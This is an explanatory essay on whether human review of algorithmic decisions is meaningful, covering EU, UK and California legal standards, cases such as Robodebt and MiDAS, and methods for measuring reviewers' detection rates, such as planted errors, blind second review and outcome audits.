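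Formal proofs could greatly reduce the time experts need to check the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026. If an expert needed 20 hours to check each manuscript by reading it, checking them all would take one expert about seven working years. If every manuscript had a formal proof, and the expert needed only an hour to check that the formal statement matched the claim, the work would take a little over four months. These times are invented, and both could be much longer for difficult results.

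Some of the manuscripts have no formal proof, so a reviewer has to follow the argument or rely on other aids. An AI checker might find some mistakes, but the one Bianchi and colleagues built missed a third of the planted mistakes in mathematics. Suppose that one manuscript in five contains a single serious mistake and that a checker with this detection rate raises no false alarms. About one in 13 of the manuscripts it passes would still contain a serious mistake. This may be good enough for deciding which papers to read first, but a mathematician who wants to build on a result would need more certainty.

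Formal proof can also help with parts of a data-mining pipeline. In the benefits office, a programmer could prove that the joining program never links two entries with different full dates of birth. If the dates in the registers are correct, that would rule out the mistake that gave Maria Lopez someone else's wages. The program could still link two people who share both a name and a date of birth. The programmer also could not prove that the model flags only fraudulent claims, because nobody can write an exact rule for which claims are fraudulent.

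## What counts as meaningful review and how to test it

Someone in the benefits office still has to decide whether to act on a flag, even with explanations, AI checkers and a joining program proven correct. Many laws require this person's review to be "meaningful". Review is meaningful if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and authority to change the result, and uses them.

The authority to change a result is separate from the ability to see that it is wrong. An investigator who may cancel any flag, but sees only Maria Lopez's joined record, can clear her but has no reason to. A programmer may know that the joining rule merges strangers but have no power to stop the accusation letters. Legislators can grant authority in a sentence, but giving reviewers the ability to detect errors is harder, and none of the main rules on human involvement sets a detection rate that reviewers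 must reach.

### What the law requires of a reviewer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. With some exceptions, its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an organisation could try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system produces.

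The official 2018 guidelines are meant to prevent this. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), reproduces the main passage. Under that passage, a decision is still automated if someone routinely applies the output without any actual influence on the result. The reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data.

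In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for lenders. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a decisive part in the lender's decision. Having a bank employee formally approve or refuse the loan therefore does not necessarily take the case outside Article 22.

A proposal to weaken Article 22 no longer appeared in a draft of the EU member states' compromise text, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026. Negotiations between the Council and the European Parliament can begin once members of the Parliament have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance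 but raise privacy concerns*. The original Article 22 applies until the two sides reach a deal.

The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject that output, stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, because research cited by Green found that the bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

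These duties do not apply yet. *Digital Omnibus On AI* (De Smedt, 2026) describes an agreement to postpone them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (Society for Computers & Law).

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restriction on automated decisions. Since February 2026, organisations have been able to fully automate most significant decisions, as long as people can contest the result and ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can issue regulations on which cases count as having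 such involvement.

California's privacy regulations, which took effect in January 2026, give a more exact definition. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on that technology.

| Rule | Authority the reviewer needs | What the reviewer must know or do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR guidelines | Can change the decision | Is competent and considers all relevant data |
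| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Can reject or reverse an output and stop the system | Understands the system's limits, interprets its output and stays aware of automation bias |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not specified beyond "meaningful" involvement | Not specified, but anyone judging the involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling |
| California regulations | Can make or change the decision | Knows how to interpret the output, and analyses it with other relevant information |

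In his 2022 survey, Green found that none of the policies calling for meaningful oversight defined it precisely. California's rule comes closer, because a business can check each part of it. But a reviewer could satisfy every rule in the table and still miss most errors. For example, the passport officers could reject any candidate the software proposed and knew what its list of candidates meant, but they were no better than students at matching faces.

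### Authority that reviewers cannot use

The EDPS paper of 2025 describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight:

- The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- Automation does not influence human judgement, and a decision is not automated if a person supervises the system.
- Operators have the authority to decide, and a workable way to override the system.
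- People and machines do better together, explanations improve oversight, and oversight makes up for a system's faults.
- Operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the right intentions.

Reviewers can have formal authority to override an algorithm but little practical ability to do so, as happened in Poland's public employment service. From 2014 to 2019, the service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

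Staff may also have goals that conflict with careful review. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, performance targets rewarded employees for issuing many debt notices, whether or not they were accurate. The EDPS also cites a hiring and lending experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that design. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

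AEPD recommends assessing reviewers' formal powers, training, independence and resources separately. A reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages each every day would have to read about 21 pages a minute, so no amount of authority or expertise would make that review meaningful.

A reviewer also needs information that the system lacks. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data-protection authority (AP), gives the example of an algorithm that rates a warehouse employee as an underperformer for clocking in late. A supervisor might know that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day. In another example, an algorithm draws the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. The AP warns that if reviewers are not allowed to consider such facts, the decision could still count as solely automated.

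This part of the guidance is the most useful for catching errors because it gives the reviewer an independent check. The call screeners in Allegheny County succeeded in much the same way. AP also acknowledges that asking people for more information can intrude on their privacy and burden them, and that reviewers may bring in their own prejudices.

### Evidence before adoption

Green doubts that better guidance will solve the problem, and wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it, first by showing that it is appropriate for the decision. He would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police, because they would be unjust even if the outputs were accurate. For other uses, the agency would consider how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much the decision depends on individual discretion. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs discretion, people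 should decide without it.

If the agency still wants people and the algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination. Green proposes starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are cheap and quick, and then testing the professionals who would use the system. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the results suggest that it improves decisions and that people can oversee it as intended. The agency would publish its evidence and need approval for the plan from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments need the city council's approval to use.

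This would put the burden of proof on the officials who choose the system rather than on the employee who later approves a wrong flag. It would also expose weak review before anyone suffers from it. But laboratory tests may make review look better than it is, because participants expect errors and have time to look for them. Green therefore also wants agencies to monitor human oversight after adoption.

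He also argues that more overrides do not fix a bad algorithm. If officials trust it so little that they want staff to overrule it often, they should improve it or stop using it. The EDPS likewise advises EU institutions, in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026), not to put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

The checklist is a voluntary self-assessment, and the EDPS states that it is not meant to establish legal compliance. But it goes further than the laws by suggesting that institutions measure how many errors their reviewers detect. It also recommends limiting the workload for each shift and letting operators halt the whole system without fear of punishment.

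### Adding a person to fix a machine

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) explain in *Humans in the Loop* why adding a person to an algorithmic system often disappoints. Designers have long divided work by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA. Policymakers fall into what the three legal scholars call the "MABA-MABA trap" when they see that an algorithm is inflexible or biased and add a human to supply what it lacks, without considering how the two will affect each other. For example, a slow reviewer can cancel the benefit of a fast system, and the system's speed can leave the reviewer no time to think.

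A person who takes over from a faulty machine can create a new danger. In 2017, the captain of the American destroyer USS John McCain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed several safeguards. Steering control then passed to another station without the helmsmen realizing it, partly because the on-screen notice was so small. The ship collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the captain but ordered a modified version of the same navigation system for other destroyers.

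Crootof and colleagues also give error rates for MiDAS, the Michigan fraud system described earlier. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong when no human took part and 44% were wrong when a human reviewed them, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. The state settled a lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every fraud finding, but there was no rule about how many errors that person should catch.

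### Reasons to keep a reviewer who catches few errors

Correcting outputs is only one of nine roles that Crootof and colleagues identify. A person may also step in when a system breaks down, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility for it. Some people are there to slow the process, help users deal with the system, preserve jobs, or simply to show that somebody has done something about automation.

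Several of these roles are good reasons to keep a reviewer even if the detection rate is low. Someone accused of fraud may want to explain herself to a person, whether or not the conversation reduces errors. An official who must sign an accusation and defend it in court has to give reasons that the claimant can contest. Requiring a signature also limits how quickly a faulty system can send out accusations, which gives other people time to notice the fault.

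These benefits depend on what the reviewer can do. An interview does little for a claimant's dignity if the interviewer has to uphold the flag whatever the claimant says. It is also unfair to hold a reviewer responsible for a mistake that the reviewer had neither the information nor the power to prevent. Crootof and colleagues use M.C. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it.

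Involving a person might also make a decision seem more legitimate, even if the reasons that person gives are wrong. Crootof and colleagues raise this possibility, citing a study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Green's worry about a false sense of security applies here too.

Green argues that agencies should not rely on reviewers to catch errors without evidence that they can, while Crootof and colleagues argue that catching errors is not the only reason to have reviewers. An agency can accept both arguments if it states what each reviewer is for. The benefits office could keep a reviewer so that claimants get a hearing, but if that reviewer catches almost no errors, the office should judge the model by the error rate it would have without review.

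### What an override rate can reveal

The easiest thing to measure is how often a reviewer rejects the system's output, because a computer can count rejections automatically. The EDPS checklist lists this "override frequency" as a possible measure, next to the detection rate. But the count alone is a poor guide to whether review is meaningful. The invented reviewer who rejected 16% of flags at random is an example.

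Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each reject 1%.

| | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer who rejects at random |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs rejected | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 100 | About 1 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 0 | About 99 |
| Agreement with the system | 99% | 99% |

Both reviewers would fail a test that treats 99% agreement as a sign of rubber-stamping. If a manager then required each to reject 5% of outputs, the perfect reviewer would have to reject 400 correct ones.

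A supervisor could tell these two reviewers apart by thoroughly investigating ten of the outputs each rejected. All ten of the outputs rejected by the perfect reviewer would be wrong, and probably none of those rejected by the other. But this test would not reveal how many errors a reviewer accepted. Someone who rejected only the ten most obvious errors would also get a perfect result, despite missing the other 90.

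An override rate is more informative if the office knows roughly how many outputs are wrong. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of outputs they reject, so:

detection rate ≤ override rate ÷ error base rate

If 20% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer rejects 1% of all outputs, the detection rate is at most 5%. The EDPS paper reports an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses domestic violence risk. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers could have caught every error if 5% of the recommendations were wrong, but at most a quarter of the errors if 20% were wrong.

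### Planted errors

An office can measure the detection rate directly by putting known errors among the real outputs. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which shows screeners realistic images of fake threats at unpredictable moments during their normal work. Screeners learn at once whether they found or missed the threat. The EDPS recommends similar tests for reviewers of automated decisions, both to measure their performance and to keep them alert.

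Suppose the benefits office plants 60 wrong flags among its 2,000 real ones, and its reviewers catch 27, or 45%. Another 60 would probably give a slightly different result, so the office should also calculate a margin of error. A common approximation is:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60) = 0.45 ± 0.13

This gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 58%. The office can be confident that its reviewers miss many of the planted errors, but it can't tell whether they catch more than half. To reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, it would have to plant about 380 errors.

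The margin matters even more when comparing results. If the reviewers catch 33 of another 60 after a training course, their rate has risen by ten percentage points, but the margin on that difference is about 18 points, so the course may have had no effect. Scores for individual reviewers are even less certain. A reviewer who catches four out of ten could have a true detection rate anywhere from 12% to 74%, so managers should not use such a small test to punish or reward anyone.

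The result also depends on which errors the office plants. The 60 might include equal numbers of three kinds.

| Kind of planted error | Caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visible in the output | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Requires looking up one fact | 8 of 20 | 40% |
| Requires redoing the work | 1 of 20 | 5% |
| All | 27 of 60 | 45% |

If 10% of real errors were of the first kind, 30% of the second and 60% of the third, the same reviewers would catch only about 24% of them. An office that plants only obvious errors could report a 90% detection rate while its reviewers miss most of the mistakes that harm people.

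Realistic errors are harder to plant in a case file than in an X-ray image. An X-ray screener judges only the image, so an artificial image can be a fair test. A careful investigator may call the claimant's employer, but an invented claimant has none, so the most thorough reviewers would be the first to recognise the test. To avoid this, the office could use old flags that investigators have already proved wrong, with the original records attached. But the test would then leave out the kinds of error that nobody has ever found.

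Planting errors can also change the detection rate it is meant to measure. If only 20 of the 2,000 real flags were wrong, adding 60 planted errors would raise the share of errors from 1% to about 4%, and reviewers tend to find a larger share of errors when errors are more common. This helps during the test, but the measured rate may not hold afterwards. Telling reviewers which planted errors they missed gives them feedback many otherwise lack, although they may also learn to recognise planted cases.

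Reviewing 60 planted flags at five minutes each takes five hours, but preparing them takes longer. Someone has to remove every planted flag that a reviewer accepts, or the office might accuse a real person because of a test. The office should also include flags it knows to be correct, so that it can measure how often reviewers wrongly reject them.

### Judging before seeing the output

Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers miss but not why. A reviewer may have failed to see a problem, or may have seen it and then trusted the system. An office can tell which happened by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the output and their final decision afterwards.

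Suppose the office later establishes the truth about 50 cases in which a reviewer initially disagreed with the system.

| | System was right | System was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer switched to the system's answer | 24 | 12 |
| Reviewer kept their own answer | 6 | 8 |

Switching to the system's answer helped in 24 cases and did harm in 12, so the system improved the reviewer's decisions overall. But the reviewer was initially right in all 20 cases where the system was wrong, and abandoned the right answer in 12 of them. More information would not have prevented those 12 errors, because the reviewer had already judged the cases correctly.

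Green considers this kind of procedure promising, and it helped in the apartment-price experiments described earlier. But it does not make reviewers reliable. The experts who scored teaching videos before seeing the AI's scores still failed to object to more than half of the planted errors.

The procedure also takes time, because the reviewer has to do the whole task. If the agency bought the system to save that work, much of the saving disappears. In a benefits office, it is difficult to hide the output, because an investigator who receives only flagged claims knows what the model concluded before opening the file. The office would have to mix in unflagged claims, and adding an equal number would double the workload. Reviewing them would also reveal some of the fraud that the model failed to flag.

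### A second reviewer who works blind

Two people can check the same output in sequence, with the second confirming or challenging the first one's decision, or they can check it separately, without knowing each other's decisions. The EDPS notes that separate reviews reduce the influence of the first judgement. The AI Act will require two people to separately verify matches from systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities.

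Separate reviews also allow an estimate of the detection rate without planted errors. Suppose the first reviewer correctly rejects 240 wrong flags, the second correctly rejects 200, and 120 of these are the same flags. The first reviewer has found 120 of the second's 200 errors, or 60%. If the first reviewer also found 60% of all errors, there were 400 in total. Together the two reviewers found 320, so about 80 got past both.

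This calculation assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently, which is often untrue. Suppose 200 of the 400 errors are in joined records like Maria Lopez's, where neither reviewer can see them. Each reviewer finds 60% of the other 200, or 120, with 72 found by both. The calculation again gives a detection rate of 60%, but each reviewer has found only 30% of all 400 errors. Two people comparing the same pair of similar faces may also miss the same error.

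High agreement between reviewers is weak evidence that they are right, because two reviewers who accept everything will always agree. Disagreements are more useful because they show which cases need a closer look. The EDPS checklist recommends recording them and resolving them through a formal process.

A second review of all 2,000 flags would take another 167 hours at five minutes each. The office could reduce the time by giving the second reviewer a random sample. It would also have to investigate the rejected flags, because the calculation requires knowing which rejections were correct.

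### Following up outcomes

Investigating reviewers' past decisions is the most direct way to find out how many real errors they catch. The EDPS checklist gives the example of auditing 10% of decision logs, sampled to include different kinds of outcome.

In the benefits office's original results, reviewers accepted 1,680 flags and rejected 320. A 10% sample would contain 168 accepted and 32 rejected flags. On average, investigators would find 16 wrong flags among those accepted and 24 among those rejected. Multiplying by ten gives 160 errors missed and 240 caught, a detection rate of 60%, which matches the true rate. For a sample this size, the 95% interval would be roughly 48% to 72%.

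This method measures real errors, including kinds that nobody thought to plant. But if a thorough investigation takes four hours, 200 would take 800 hours. As the EDPS points out, the decisions in the sample have also already taken effect, and anyone outside the sample gets no benefit from the check itself. The EDPS suggests sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system is uncertain. The office would then have to weight the results so that the extra cases do not distort the overall rate.

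Some organisations test review using outcomes they already see, such as appeals, because this is cheaper. But people may rarely appeal, as with Cigna's denials, and most organisations never learn what would have happened if they had decided differently.

A wrong decision can also lead to outcomes that make it look correct. A claimant who is falsely accused may repay the money because she can't afford a lawyer, and a simple count of outcomes would treat the flag as correct. To use her case to test the reviewer, an investigator has to find out what she actually earned, whether or not she contested the accusation.
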